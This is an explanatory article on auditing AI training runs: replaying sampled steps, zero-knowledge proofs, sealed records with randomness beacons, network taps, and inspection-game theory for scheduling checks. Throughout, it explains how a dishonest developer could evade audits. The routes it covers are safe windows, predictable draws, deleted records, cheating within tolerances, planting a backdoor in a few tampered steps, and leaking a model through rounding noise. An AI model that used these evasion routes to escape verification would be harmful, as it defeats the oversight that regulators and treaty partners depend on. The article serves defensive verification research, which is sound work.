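# Scheduling random audits of a training run when checking is far slower than training

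## What does a verifier recompute, and how much slower is checking than training?

Auditing a training run means checking whether a developer trained an AI model as it declared. The most direct method is to redo the arithmetic for a small piece of the run from its recorded inputs and compare the result with the developer's record. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, and even a single piece often takes the auditor far longer than it took the developer. Auditors can therefore check only a small random sample, and how they draw and schedule that sample determines what a dishonest developer can do without being detected.

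In the literature, the prover runs the training and claims to have followed the declared procedure, and the verifier tests that claim. In a commercial setting, a client who pays a provider to adapt a language model receives a finished model and a plausible record of falling error. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) point out in *ReplayAudit* that neither shows the provider did the agreed work, since it may have skipped updates, changed the settings or made up the records.

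The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of models trained with more than about 10^25 arithmetic operations, and regulators depend on those developers to report the count. Relying on self-reports is harder between states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that a state may refuse to limit its own AI development if it cannot trust that others are doing the same.

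*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) made an early, detailed proposal for this governmental case. Chips would save snapshots of the model at random moments, and the developer would keep a transcript of the run, with its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would later test whether the transcript leads to the snapshots. Shavit considered rerunning the whole transcript but rejected the idea because it would take as much compute as the original run, the developer would have to reveal its secrets, and hardware noise would make two honest runs diverge. He instead chose Proof-of-Learning, a 2021 scheme by Jia and colleagues in which the verifier reruns only selected segments between two saved points. Most later designs also rerun only selected segments.

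### One training step and its state

A neural network computes with a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In one training step, the computer runs a batch of data through the network, measures the error, works out how each weight contributed to it, and adjusts all the weights slightly. A large run may take 100,000 such steps. The developer periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy from which training can resume.

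The weights alone are not enough to resume exactly. The optimizer, the rule that turns measured errors into weight changes, usually has a memory of its own: the common AdamW optimizer keeps two running averages for every weight. The size of the changes follows a schedule, so the verifier also needs the current position in that schedule. It needs the state of the random-number generator and the place in the dataset where the next batch begins. Xia and colleagues treat all of this together as the training state, because leaving any of it out can change the course of the run even when the saved weights look plausible. If S(i) is the full state after step i and x(i) is the batch for that step, the declared procedure T fixes what should happen:

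S(i) = T(S(i−1), x(i))

A check repeats the right-hand side and compares the result with the recorded S(i).

Suppose the prover saved a checkpoint every five steps and the verifier draws step 35. The prover hands over the checkpoint from step 30 and the batches for steps 31 to 35. The verifier confirms that these files match the fingerprints the prover committed to earlier, loads the complete state, runs the five steps in order, and compares states and reported values along the way. The verifier rejects if it finds a mismatch or a missing file.

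Xia and colleagues tried this on a 100-step run with a model of 7 billion weights. At step 35 they planted a false report of how far the weights had moved. The recorded value was zero, the recomputed value was about 0.085, and the verifier rejected the run. By then it had reached the eighth of its ten random targets and replayed 34 steps. That took about 145 seconds, while training all 100 steps took 363 seconds.

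Those 34 steps for eight targets show that counting checks alone understates the work. With checkpoints every g steps, a randomly drawn target needs (g + 1)/2 replayed steps on average, which is 3 if g is 5 but about 50 if g is 100 (own calculation). Saving checkpoints more often shortens the replay but requires more storage. For a model with 405 billion weights, one copy of the weights alone takes about 810 gigabytes.

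A check tests only whether a step follows from the state before it, not whether that earlier state was computed honestly. If the prover cheats at step 35 and trains honestly afterward, every later state differs from that of an honest run, but each later step still passes when checked by itself. Only a replay that includes step 35 can expose the fraud.

### Why the arithmetic must be reproducible

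Computers round their results, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. From left to right, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000, then does the same with the second 4 and ends at 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, add up thousands of partial results in whatever order they finish, so repeating the same training step can give slightly different weights. *OVIG* (2026), a design for verifying training on other devices, lists different chips and different low-level code as further causes of such differences between honest parties.

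One response is to allow a tolerance. In *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking scientists' training runs, the verifier measures how far its result is from the recorded weights, relative to how far the weights moved over the segment. But a prover can cheat within any tolerance, a little at a time. Xia and colleagues therefore require bit-for-bit agreement, which they obtained on all 2,100 steps they replayed with models of 7 to 14 billion weights.

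Exact agreement requires the prover to fix the order of its additions, which slows training. The size of the slowdown varies a great deal with the set-up. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) reports slowdowns for a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight GPUs, ranging from 1.6% with inputs of 2,048 tokens (word fragments) to 8.2% with inputs of 8,192. Xia and colleagues measured 13% to 50% at the same model size, on shorter inputs. The choice of low-level code probably explains part of the gap, since Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues picked reproducible routines for each operation instead of using standard software's blanket setting. Their figures cover only one way of spreading a model over several GPUs. For another common way, the reproducible settings they tested cut communication speed between chips by 64% to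 89%.

An overhead of a few percent therefore looks attainable for a developer that has tuned its software for reproducible training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes reproducible training routines with "minimal performance overhead", but this is the developer's own description, which is weaker evidence than a measurement.

Reproducing a run on a different make of chip is harder, and it matters because the verifier may not have the same hardware as the prover. *CertiSum* (2026) presents a method that produced bit-identical results when training an 8-billion-weight model on AMD and NVIDIA chips. *OPEN-1B* (2026) went further and made every step of a small model's training repeatable on ordinary processors, but its core matrix operations were several times slower than the standard ones.

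### Check time and audited fraction

Even with perfect reproducibility, checking a training step usually takes much longer than running it did. Llama 3.1 405B trained on 16,384 GPUs, and no verifier will keep a second cluster of that size idle for audits. Both sides must also trust the machines used for checking. Shavit proposed a "trusted cluster" of chips, cut off from outside networks to prevent leaks and large enough only for small amounts of training. Developers also tune their code to their own chips, so the same code uses a verifier's chips less efficiently.

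The check time D is the number of training steps the prover completes while the verifier carries out one check. The audited fraction f is the share of steps that the verifier checks. If a replay facility has 1% of the prover's computing power and a step takes ten times as much work there, one check takes 100 × 10 = 1,000 times as long as a training step, so D = 1,000 (own calculation). This value is an assumption for worked examples, not a measurement from a working facility, and it presumes that the verifier can start directly from the state before the drawn step.

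A facility that does one check at a time can audit at most 1/D of the steps. With D = 1,000, that is 0.1%, or 100 checks in a run of 100,000 steps.

Adding machines increases throughput, the number of checks per day, but doesn't necessarily reduce latency, the time one check takes. Ten such facilities could run ten checks at once, which would increase throughput tenfold and raise f to 1%. Each result would still arrive 1,000 steps after its check began, and by then the prover would have built 1,000 further steps on top of the suspect one. To cut latency, the verifier must split a single check across machines. It can do this to some extent within one step, as the prover does, but it can't run the steps between a checkpoint and its target in parallel, because each step needs the output of the one before.

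### Proofs in place of replay

A zero-knowledge proof avoids the need for a trusted facility. It certifies cryptographically that a computation followed stated rules, without revealing the model or the data. The verifier can check the proof in moments or minutes. Generating it is the slow part, so D here is the number of training steps that pass while the prover generates one proof.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) traces the slowness to a few causes. Proof systems use exact whole-number arithmetic, while AI chips are fast because they use short, rounded numbers. The proof must also account for every intermediate value, not just the result. For one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-weight model, these values pass through about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory, layer by layer. The prover has to commit cryptographically to them and often has to move them between memories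 more than once.

The best measurements concern LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. For models of 3 to 13 billion weights, the same survey lists 122 to 249 seconds per proved step, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Xia and colleagues needed 327 seconds in their own test of the 13-billion-weight case, with inputs of 2,048 tokens. If one GPU trains and another of the same kind proves, those figures again put D near 1,000. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports only 17 to 31 seconds per step, but this is hard to compare with the other figures because the survey lists the size of the base model as unreported.

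Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote an estimate from Baker and colleagues that proofs would multiply the computation needed for full training by about 500,000. At that rate, a prover using its entire cluster would take as long to prove one training step as to run 500,000 steps, which is five times the length of a 100,000-step run. With 1% of the cluster, proving one step would take as long as running 50 million training steps (own calculation).

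Similar overheads matter less when the unit being proved is small. In an informal experiment on very small models, proving one output token took over a million times as much computation as producing it. At a millionfold overhead, a company that set aside 0.1% of its computing power could still prove one token in a billion, which may be a useful rate for a service that produces many billions of tokens. That estimate is optimistic, because a proof about one token also has to cover the text before it, and 10,000 tokens of context could add another factor of 10,000. A training run has fewer than a billion steps to sample from, and each step involves an enormous amount of arithmetic, so a verifier who insists on proofs of whole steps will not get any.

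Sampling within the step as well makes the proof much smaller. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider a model with 405 billion weights. Proving every multiplication in one step would take about 5.5 × 10^18 elementary constraints. They assume that 1,024 GPUs can handle a billion constraints per second, so the proof would take 5.5 billion seconds, or some 170 years (own calculation). In their design, the verifier picks 4,605 random entries from each large matrix product, and the prover proves only those. This cuts the count to 2.6 × 10^13 constraints and the time to about seven hours. If someone has altered at least 1% of the entries in a product, the chance that all 4,605 picks miss them is at most 0.99^4605, about 10^−20.

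A proof about one operation would take only around 20 seconds on the same machines, and a proof about one layer's forward or backward pass just under two minutes. If a training step takes about one second, the paper's nominal figure, D is roughly 20 for an operation, 110 for one layer's pass in either direction, and 26,000 for the sampled full step (own calculation). The work can also be split efficiently across more machines, so 16,384 GPUs could finish the full-step proof in 25 minutes using the same total GPU-hours.

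Checking only part of a step can miss violations, because a proof about one layer takes that layer's input as given. If the prover swapped the batch, every layer may have processed the wrong data correctly, and the fraud shows only where the data enter the first layer. A verifier who checks parts of steps therefore has to know where each kind of violation would appear. All these timings are also design estimates. They assume a proving speed that the paper calls possibly optimistic, and nobody had yet produced such a proof for the backward pass of a full language model's training in the arithmetic that GPUs use.

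*zkLLMPoT* (2026) checks the finished model instead of the training steps. Its proof certifies that the model reaches a claimed result on inputs that an auditor chose. The proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models of a little over a billion weights, and it stays fast however long the training lasted. But it cannot show which data the developer used or how much computing went into the model, which is what rules on AI development tend to concern.

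### What a small sample can catch

Let the prover violate the procedure in k steps, and let the verifier draw every step independently with probability f. One violating step escapes with probability 1 − f. All k escape with probability (1 − f) multiplied by itself k times, so the chance of catching at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

The table gives values for a single facility with D = 1,000 and for ten of them side by side (own calculation).

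| Violating steps k | Detection at f = 0.001 | Detection at f = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 95% | over 99.9% |

The probability of detection reaches 95% when k is about 3/f. A verifier who draws a fixed number of different steps has a slightly higher chance of detection than the formula gives. Xia and colleagues calculate that drawing 10 of 200 steps catches at least one of five violations with probability 22.8%, compared with 22.6% if each step were drawn independently with probability 5%.

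Random sampling therefore works against cheating that needs many steps, which includes much of the cheating that regulators worry about. Secretly training on extra data is one example. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider a prover who uses α times as much data as it declared, so that a share 1 − 1/α of its steps contains undeclared data. Q random checks of the input data then detect the undeclared data with probability 1 − α^−Q. A 99% chance of detection takes 7 checks if the prover doubled its data and 49 if it added only a tenth. Both are within the 100 checks that a single slow facility can manage in a 100,000-step run.

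Random replay doesn't have to burden an honest prover much either. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines it with a quick fingerprint of the weights at every step. In the paper's test with a 2-billion-weight model, training took at most 1.19 times as long.

The same sample is close to useless against a short violation. Xia and colleagues list as one threat a provider who tampers with chosen updates to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour activated by a secret trigger. If tampering with ten steps is enough, a verifier with f = 0.001 misses it 99 times in 100. Whether a 1% or even a 63% risk of being caught keeps a prover honest depends on what it stands to lose. The formula holds only if the prover had to commit to its records before the steps were drawn and could not predict which ones would be chosen.

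## When does a prover have a safe window, and what do sealed records change?

A safe window is a period when the prover knows that the verifier will not check its work, or is unusually unlikely to. The detection formula assumes that no such period exists, since it gives every step the same risk f. But a prover who can tell the risky steps from the safe ones will cheat only on the safe ones.

The simplest case is a verifier who can only check steps live, because nobody keeps the data needed to check earlier ones. With D = 1,000, each check occupies the verifier while the prover completes another 1,000 steps. The prover can usually see a check begin, since it has to hand over the model's state and the batch. If the check is a zero-knowledge proof, the prover generates the proof itself. Each check it sees begin therefore gives it 1,000 safe steps. If it cheats in all of them, the true chance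 of detection is zero, but the formula gives 63% because the audited fraction is still 0.1%.

Safe windows have at least four other sources. A verifier with a fixed quota of checks leaves the rest of the run unchecked once it has used them up. If the prover is allowed to delete old records, it knows that nobody can check the steps they belonged to. If it can predict the random numbers used for the draws, it knows which steps are safe before it runs them. Finally, a check can finish too late, so that the verifier discovers the violation only after the prover has copied the model out of the building or put it to use.

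### Committing first and drawing afterwards

Recent designs deal with the busy verifier by making the prover record its training in a form it can't change later. The random choice of what the verifier will check must come after this recording. Xia and colleagues describe the procedure in detail.

Before training, the client and the provider fix the specification: the base model, the training settings and a fingerprint of the dataset. They also register the number of checks, the rule for drawing steps and the rule for choosing the random number, so neither side can change them later.

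During training, the provider computes a hash of each step's record. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and nobody can feasibly find a second file that gives the same string. Publishing the hash therefore commits the provider to the file without revealing it. The provider mixes in a random value, called a salt, so nobody can work out the contents by hashing likely guesses. Links between the hashes fix the order of the records.

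The record has to cover the specification's fingerprint, the batch and the checkpoint. When Xia and colleagues left out the fingerprint, a provider could swap the base model unnoticed. Without the batch, the provider could use undeclared data, and without the checkpoint, it could forge the state from which a replay starts.

After the last step, the provider seals the run. It hashes the records' hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash remains, the root of a Merkle tree. The provider can later show that a record belongs under this root using only the hashes along one path through the tree, about 17 for 100,000 steps (own calculation). The verifier receives the root, the number of steps and a hash of the final model, and acknowledges the seal.

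Nobody can learn which steps the verifier will check until the records are sealed. Xia and colleagues use the first number that drand publishes after the seal. Drand is a public randomness beacon, a service in which independent organisations jointly produce a new random number every few seconds. Nobody can predict the number unless enough of the organisations collude. The verifier hashes this number together with the last hash in the provider's chain, and the result determines which records are drawn. The provider then hands over those records for replay.

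The draws must depend on the outside number as well as the seal. If they depended on the seal alone, the provider could work them out before submitting anything and, if they exposed a violation, change one salt and try again. In the earlier example, 10 draws from 200 steps miss all five violations 77% of the time, so the first or second attempt would usually succeed. Even if the draws would expose the provider 99% of the time, it would need only about 100 attempts, each requiring little hashing (own calculation). The same trick works if the provider can prepare several seals and submit whichever turns out best, so Xia and colleagues require that it cannot choose among seals or beacon rounds after seeing the numbers.

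Their main prototype generated its random numbers locally, but a separate 20-step test on a tiny model used drand. In that test, drand's random number selected steps 6, 7 and 13, which exposed a fabricated update at step 7.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues rely on a secret number instead. The verifier picks it before training, publishes a commitment to it, and reveals it once the prover's records are frozen. The commitment also protects the prover, because the verifier can't switch to another number to inspect a step that interests it for other reasons. But if the number leaks to the prover during the run, the prover can place every violation outside the drawn positions. A beacon avoids this risk because its number doesn't exist during the run.

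### Why a busy verifier no longer helps the prover

Once the prover has sealed its records, it no longer matters what the verifier was doing while a step ran. A verifier who was occupied from step 5,001 to step 6,000 can still draw step 5,400 a week later. In the earlier example, the prover cheated in 1,000 steps during a single live check and ran no risk. If that prover has to seal all 100,000 steps of its run and the verifier then draws 100 of them, the verifier has a 63% chance of drawing at least one violation (own calculation). The verifier uses the same facility and does the same number of checks as before. A large D still limits the number of checks and delays the results, but the prover can't use it to find safe steps.

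If the draw happens at the end of the run, though, checking can't start until then, and at D = 1,000 a single facility needs as long as the run itself took to do those 100 checks. A violation early in training may go unnoticed for months. Drawing during the run avoids leaving the facility idle, but the prover then learns some of the results while it can still act on them.

### Drawing at the end: OVIG

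*OVIG* is a design for companies that pay someone else to adapt a model. The model's owner publishes the complete task on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can rewrite. The task includes the random seeds, the order of the data and the learning rates, so the provider cannot pick convenient batches. The provider then trains the model, saving its state only at the end of each interval of s steps. Afterwards, the provider posts two Merkle roots, one for the final model and one for the sequence of saved states.

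A later block of the chain, or a public beacon, then supplies the randomness that selects the intervals. Each member of a committee replays them and votes. The replay may run on a different make of GPU, so the committee compares gradients (the computed directions of change for the weights) and tolerates differences up to a limit measured in advance on honest runs. If a selected interval fails, the provider loses its fee and part or all of a deposit.

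The intervals form a chain in which each one starts from the saved state where the previous one ended. The first and last states must match the declared starting model and the delivered model. Without these links, a prover could seal an honest run and deliver a model from a different run.

In a test with a 4-billion-weight model, lengthening the interval from s = 1 to s = 2,000 steps cut the stored and transmitted evidence by a factor of 1,996. The verifier then has to replay 2,000 steps for every draw, which is feasible when a single GPU can replay what another GPU trained. But if each step takes the verifier 1,000 times as long as it took the prover, one check would take as long as 2 million training steps, or 20 runs of 100,000 steps (own calculation).

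Long intervals also catch less for the same amount of replay. Suppose a prover cheats in 1,000 consecutive steps of a 100,000-step run, all within one 2,000-step interval. A verifier who replays one random interval has a 2% chance of finding the fraud, while one who replays 2,000 individual steps, each drawn at random, is practically certain to find it (own calculation). The second method keeps the replay to 2,000 steps only if the prover has saved the state before each of those steps.

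### Drawing during the run: SciCheck

*SciCheck* divides training into epochs, or complete passes through the dataset. At the end of each epoch, the scientist training the model posts one Merkle root to a shared ledger. The hash of the ledger's next block then selects segments of the epoch for checking. The scientist keeps the selected segments and deletes the rest, so the disk never holds more than one epoch of unselected records. In tests with small models, this cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17, for example from 2,312 to 140 megabytes.

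The drawback is a new safe window. The basic design fixes the total number of draws for the run, and the scientist sees them one epoch at a time. After the last draw, the scientist can invent the remaining records without risk. With 10 draws spread over 25 epochs, the last draw comes on average nearly two epochs before the end (own calculation).

In the experiments, forgers who stopped training early and invented the rest, without regard to the draws, passed a 10-segment spot-check 31% to 49% of the time when they invented the last tenth of the run, and never when they invented the last half. A forger who knows when the draws happen and waits for the tenth before inventing anything passes every time.

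One fix, which the paper proposes but does not test, is to give each segment the same independent chance of being checked. Past draws then can't be used to predict later ones, but the verifier's workload varies: if it expects 10 checks, it will usually face between 7 and 13 (own calculation). The experiments also left out the ledger and drew all segments when each run started, so the storage savings are based on measured checkpoint sizes, not a working deployment. Unlike *OVIG*, the protocol as described does not require the segments to form one continuous run that ends at the submitted model, though comparing the hashes where segments meet would be enough to add this.

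### Letting the verifier's equipment make the commitment

In the designs so far, the prover makes the commitments itself, so it could seal the records of a plausible run while its main cluster does something else. Some proposals for agreements between states instead use network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable, to make the commitments.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every link between a data centre and the outside world. The taps hash all traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier. An optical splitter gives the prover a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the prover can check that no secrets leave with the hashes. The prover stores the traffic for as long as the agreement requires. The verifier can later ask for any part of it, as often as it likes, and a secure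 facility compares that part with the hashes. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random requests have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there was.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft, builds a larger inspection scheme around such taps. Its principle is "capture everything, challenge and audit random samples after". A simple tap handles only a stream of bytes and can't detect where one file ends and the next begins. The verifier therefore has to request stretches long enough to contain whole files, or use an index that the prover supplies and the secure facility checks.

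Taps at the edge of a data centre suit services that answer users' requests, because the requests and answers cross that edge. In training, most of the relevant traffic flows between chips inside the building and is far heavier than the traffic at the edge. According to the draft, taps inside would probably have to record random samples of it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want verifier-owned taps between the training cluster's machines, alongside the prover's own commitments. A step drawn for audit would have to match both the tap records and the commitments, and a count of the exchanges on the network would reveal undeclared extra steps. They still need a reliable way to match the bytes on the cable to the numbers in the model, and they list this as an open problem.

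| Design | Who makes the commitment | When the records become final | What selects the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | Prover | End of the run | First beacon number after the seal |
| *OVIG* | Prover | End of the run | Later block hash or beacon number |
| *SciCheck* | Prover | End of each epoch | Hash of the next block |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Prover, with verifier's taps as a cross-check | End of the run, or of each shorter window | Verifier's committed secret; a beacon is an option for windows |
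| Cankaya and colleagues | Verifier's taps | Continuously | Verifier's requests at any time |

### When records expire

A verifier can audit a past step only while the prover still has the record of it. The record's hash lets the verifier recognise the right file, but the verifier can't recompute a training step from a hash.

Keeping the weights from every step is impractical for large models. One copy of a 405-billion-weight model's weights takes 810 gigabytes, so a run of 100,000 steps would produce 81,000 terabytes (own calculation). Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a rolling retention window, in which the prover stores the weights after every step and deletes the oldest copies. A window of 100 steps needs 81 terabytes, which they consider modest compared with the storage such training clusters already have.

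Those figures cover only the weights. If the prover also stores the optimizer's two running averages, at four bytes per number, the state at one step takes up about 4 terabytes, and 100 steps take up about 400 (own calculation).

Now suppose the records last 100 steps, and the verifier draws a step to check only when it is free to begin a check, every 1,000 steps. At step 5,000 it can choose only among steps 4,901 to 5,000, because the prover has already deleted the records of steps 4,001 to 4,900. The verifier therefore cannot check 900 of every 1,000 steps, and a prover who knows the schedule can cheat in all of them. Sealing helps the verifier very little here, because the prover again needs only to watch when the verifier is busy.

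The remedy is to separate the draw from the check. A check may take hours, but a draw takes only as long as getting a random number. The verifier can therefore draw soon after each seal, while all the records still exist, and queue the selected steps for checking. The prover deletes the other records and keeps the selected ones until the verifier has checked them. *SciCheck* does this once per epoch. A large language model may see most of its training data only once, so the whole run would be a single epoch and its developer would have to seal records in blocks shorter than an epoch.

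Suppose the prover seals its records every 50 steps, and a beacon number then selects each step in the block with probability 0.001. The prover fills the next block while it waits for the draw. If the draw arrives before that block is full, the prover never has to hold more than 100 steps of records awaiting a draw, and their weights take up the same 81 terabytes as before. About 95% of blocks contain no selected step, and the prover can delete them. Each selected step occupies another 810 gigabytes until its check is over, so ten steps in the queue add about 8 terabytes (own calculation). Every step now has the same risk of selection, whatever the verifier is doing.

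Alternatively, the prover could keep occasional checkpoints throughout the run and rebuild a missing record by training again from the nearest one. The verifier could then check the rebuilt record against the old hash. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the weights take up 81 terabytes for the entire run, but rebuilding 100 drawn steps means repeating about 50,000 training steps, half the computation of the run. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, the repeated work falls to about 5,000 steps and the storage for weights rises to 810 terabytes (own calculation). Keeping only the drawn records takes less storage and less computation, but the verifier then can't later check a step it didn't draw at the time.

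When steps are drawn early, the prover may also know for hours or days that the verifier is going to check a step in which it cheated. The prover can no longer alter the record of that step, but it can still delete it. If the verifier responded to a missing record by drawing another step, the prover could avoid being caught by deleting the record of every selected violation.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore treat a missing record, a late proof or a failed replay as a rejection and do not allow a new draw. Under their rules for short windows, the verifier must commit to its secret number, or both sides must agree on a beacon rule, before the window opens. The prover's records must be publicly frozen before the number is revealed, and the prover must answer before the material expires. Their detection bound for a single draw at the end of the run does not automatically apply to a series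 of windows, and they leave that calculation to future work.

A rule this strict also punishes an honest prover whose disk fails, so a sensible prover would keep a second copy of every drawn record. Mismatches can also have innocent causes, and *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* mentions flipped bits and software errors. It warns that checks lose their deterrent effect if the prover can pass off every anomaly as a malfunction, but that the agreement soon collapses if the verifier treats every fault as a breach. The draft calls for an agreed procedure of escalating investigation but does not yet specify one.

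### What a seal does not prove

Sealing a record stops the prover from changing it later but does not make it true. A prover can invent a result and seal it like any other, and the verifier will find out only if a check covers that step. Passing an audit means that the checked intervals agree with the sealed records. As Xia and colleagues point out, it does not establish whether the rest of the run was honest, how much computing the provider used, or whether the final model is any good. Replay also does not expose poisoned data that the prover declared openly, because every step trained on it recomputes correctly.

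Sealing also can't undo harm that occurs before a check finishes. If a training step takes one second, a check with D = 1,000 takes about 17 minutes, and the sampled full-step proof that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose takes about seven hours. Waiting in the queue adds to these times. A prover may need less time than that to hand the model to someone else, so some schedules would delay the model's release until the checks are complete.

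A verifier cannot use records from one cluster to detect undeclared work on another. Inside a monitored building, the taps that Cankaya and colleagues propose would make it harder to get the results of a secret computation out, but would not directly prevent the computation. How much harder depends on how exactly the verifier can replay the declared work. If replay has to tolerate small rounding differences, a prover can hide information in the model's ordinary answers. For a cluster of 200,000 GPUs running at full capacity, Cankaya and colleagues estimate a worst-case leak of about 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact replay would prevent most of this leakage.

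Hidden data centres are a harder problem, because the verifier can't install taps in a building it doesn't know about. One reader of the working draft objected that a government could collude with its own companies to build such sites, and that any agreement would need at least a trusted way to track chips. The draft's author agreed that the problem is important and comes before the scheme, but left it out of scope because it is more political than technical.

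## How should a limited number of checks be spread over time?

Inspection games are a branch of game theory that analyses how an inspector with too few inspections should use them against an inspectee who wants to break a rule and carefully chooses when. In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) trace the field to Cold War studies of arms control. Dresher published what was probably the first such game in 1962 and suggested a nuclear test ban as one application. In a training run, the verifier is the inspector and the prover is the inspectee.

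### The deterrence threshold

The smallest inspection game lasts a single period. The prover either complies or violates, and the verifier decides at the same time whether to check. Suppose the prover's payoff is 0 for complying, g for an undetected violation, and −F for a detected one. Assume the verifier loses 1 by checking and 100 by missing a violation. Each cell gives the verifier's payoff first and the prover's second.

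| | Prover complies | Prover violates |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier checks | −1, 0 | −1, −F |
| Verifier does not check | 0, 0 | −100, g |

The only stable outcome is for both sides to choose at random. If the verifier always checks, the prover complies, and the verifier spends effort on checks that find nothing. If the verifier therefore stops checking, the prover violates, which makes checking worthwhile again.

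If the verifier checks with probability p, a violation brings the prover (1 − p)g − pF on average, while compliance brings 0. The two are equal when

p = g/(g + F)

This is the deterrence threshold, above which a violation no longer benefits the violator. The general solution for two-by-two games in *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) gives the same value.

The threshold depends only on the prover's gain and loss. The verifier's costs determine how often the prover violates when both sides randomise. With the numbers in the table, the verifier is indifferent between checking and not checking if the prover violates once in 100 periods (own calculation). A verifier that can publicly commit to checking with a probability just above the threshold does better, because the prover then has no reason to violate.

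A violation that spans many training steps is deterred only if the chance of catching at least one of those steps exceeds the threshold. With an audited fraction of 0.001, that chance is about 1% for ten violating steps, so the loss must be about 100 times the gain. The loss must be 9.5 times the gain for 100 steps, and 0.6 times for 1,000 steps. If the loss is nine times the gain, the threshold is 10%, and the same audited fraction deters any violation that needs at least 106 steps (own calculation).

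For a company that would forfeit a fee and a deposit, F is mostly a sum set by contract. It is much harder to estimate what a state would gain from secretly training a more capable model, or what it would lose if others found out. Avenhaus and Krieger note that in many applications such payoffs can be estimated only very roughly, or not at all, so they prefer schedules that don't require these estimates, where such schedules exist.

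### When the prover sees checks being used up

Dresher's game has n periods and m inspections, with m smaller than n. The prover violates at most once. It sees each inspection as it happens, so it always knows how many are left. Von Stengel extends the game to several violations with different rewards. If a violation is detected, the game ends and the prover loses b times the reward it was trying to get.

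This prover can afford to wait. Once the verifier has used its last check, the prover can cheat in any remaining period without risk. But if the verifier holds its checks back for too long, the prover can cheat early. The solution comes from working backward from the last period. At each stage the two sides play a two-by-two game, and its cells contain the values of the shorter games that may follow. Von Stengel's result uses the sum

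s(n, m) = C(n, 0)·b^m + C(n, 1)·b^(m−1) + … + C(n, m)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i periods out of n. With n periods and m checks left, the verifier should check in the next period with probability

s(n−1, m−1) / s(n, m)

With four periods, one check, a reward of 1 and b = 1, the prover loses as much if caught as it gains if it succeeds. Then s(4, 1) = 1 + 4 = 5 and s(3, 0) = 1, and the verifier checks in the first period with probability 1/5. As long as the check is unused, this probability rises to 1/4 in the second period, 1/3 in the third and 1 in the fourth.

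If the prover violates in the first period, it succeeds with probability 4/5 and is caught with probability 1/5, so its expected payoff is 4/5 − 1/5 = 3/5. If it instead waits until after the check to violate, it gains 1 unless the check comes in the last period, in which case it gains nothing. The check comes last with probability 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 2/5, so the expected payoff is again 3/5. The game is worth −3/5 to the verifier.

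At the start, each of the first three periods has a 1/5 chance of containing the check, and the last has a 2/5 chance. The last period's chance is higher to make waiting less attractive. If the verifier gave all four periods the same chance, a prover who waited would succeed three times in four, for an expected payoff of 3/4 (own calculation).

If the prover must seal the records of all four periods before the verifier draws one at random, it has to decide whether to cheat without knowing which period will be checked. If it cheats, it escapes with probability 3/4 and is caught with probability 1/4, so its expected payoff is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2, and the game is worth −1/2 to the verifier (own calculation). The value is −3/5 when the prover can see the check being used, so that knowledge makes the verifier worse off by 1/10.

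With heavier penalties, the verifier can deter cheating with sealed draws but not with visible checks. If b = 3, a prover facing the sealed draw expects 3/4 − 3/4 = 0, which is exactly the deterrence threshold. A prover who can see the check still expects 3/7, and no finite penalty reduces that to zero, because a patient prover never has to risk the penalty. In a longer game with 100 periods, ten checks and b = 9, sealed draws reduce the prover's expected gain from one violation to zero, while visible checks leave it at a fifth of the reward (own calculation).

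If detection ends the game with no further penalty (b = 0), visibility makes no difference. The prover then has nothing to lose by cheating early, and von Stengel finds that the verifier should be equally likely to check any set of m periods.

The verifier usually doesn't know whether it has already missed a violation, but its best checking probabilities don't depend on that. In the four-period example, a prover who plans up to three violations worth 1 each expects 6/5 instead of 3/5, but the verifier should still check with probabilities 1/5, 1/4, 1/3 and 1. Von Stengel proves that this holds only if the penalty is proportional to the reward at stake in each violation.

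Dresher's game describes a verifier who does a fixed number of live checks on a training run. It also resembles the basic version of *SciCheck*, which reveals a fixed total of draws one epoch at a time. The best strategy for such a verifier is to raise the probability of a check toward the end, but the verifier can avoid the problem by giving up the fixed total. Suppose it checks each of the four periods independently with probability 1/4. A violation in any period then gives the prover an expected payoff of 1/2, the same as with a sealed draw, even if the prover sees every check. The verifier still does one check on average, but 32% of runs get no check and 26% get two or more (own calculation). Von Stengel suggests a similar extension of his model, in which a treaty would fix the overall frequency of inspections and a public randomisation device would produce them.

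### When a late discovery costs more

In these games, a violation is worth the same to the prover however late the verifier finds it. That is too simple if the prover keeps benefiting until the violation is found, for example by using undeclared data in step after step. Diamond (1982) studied losses that grow with delay, building on earlier work about machines that fail unnoticed. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, apply the same game to a plant that secretly pollutes a river, where the damage grows daily.

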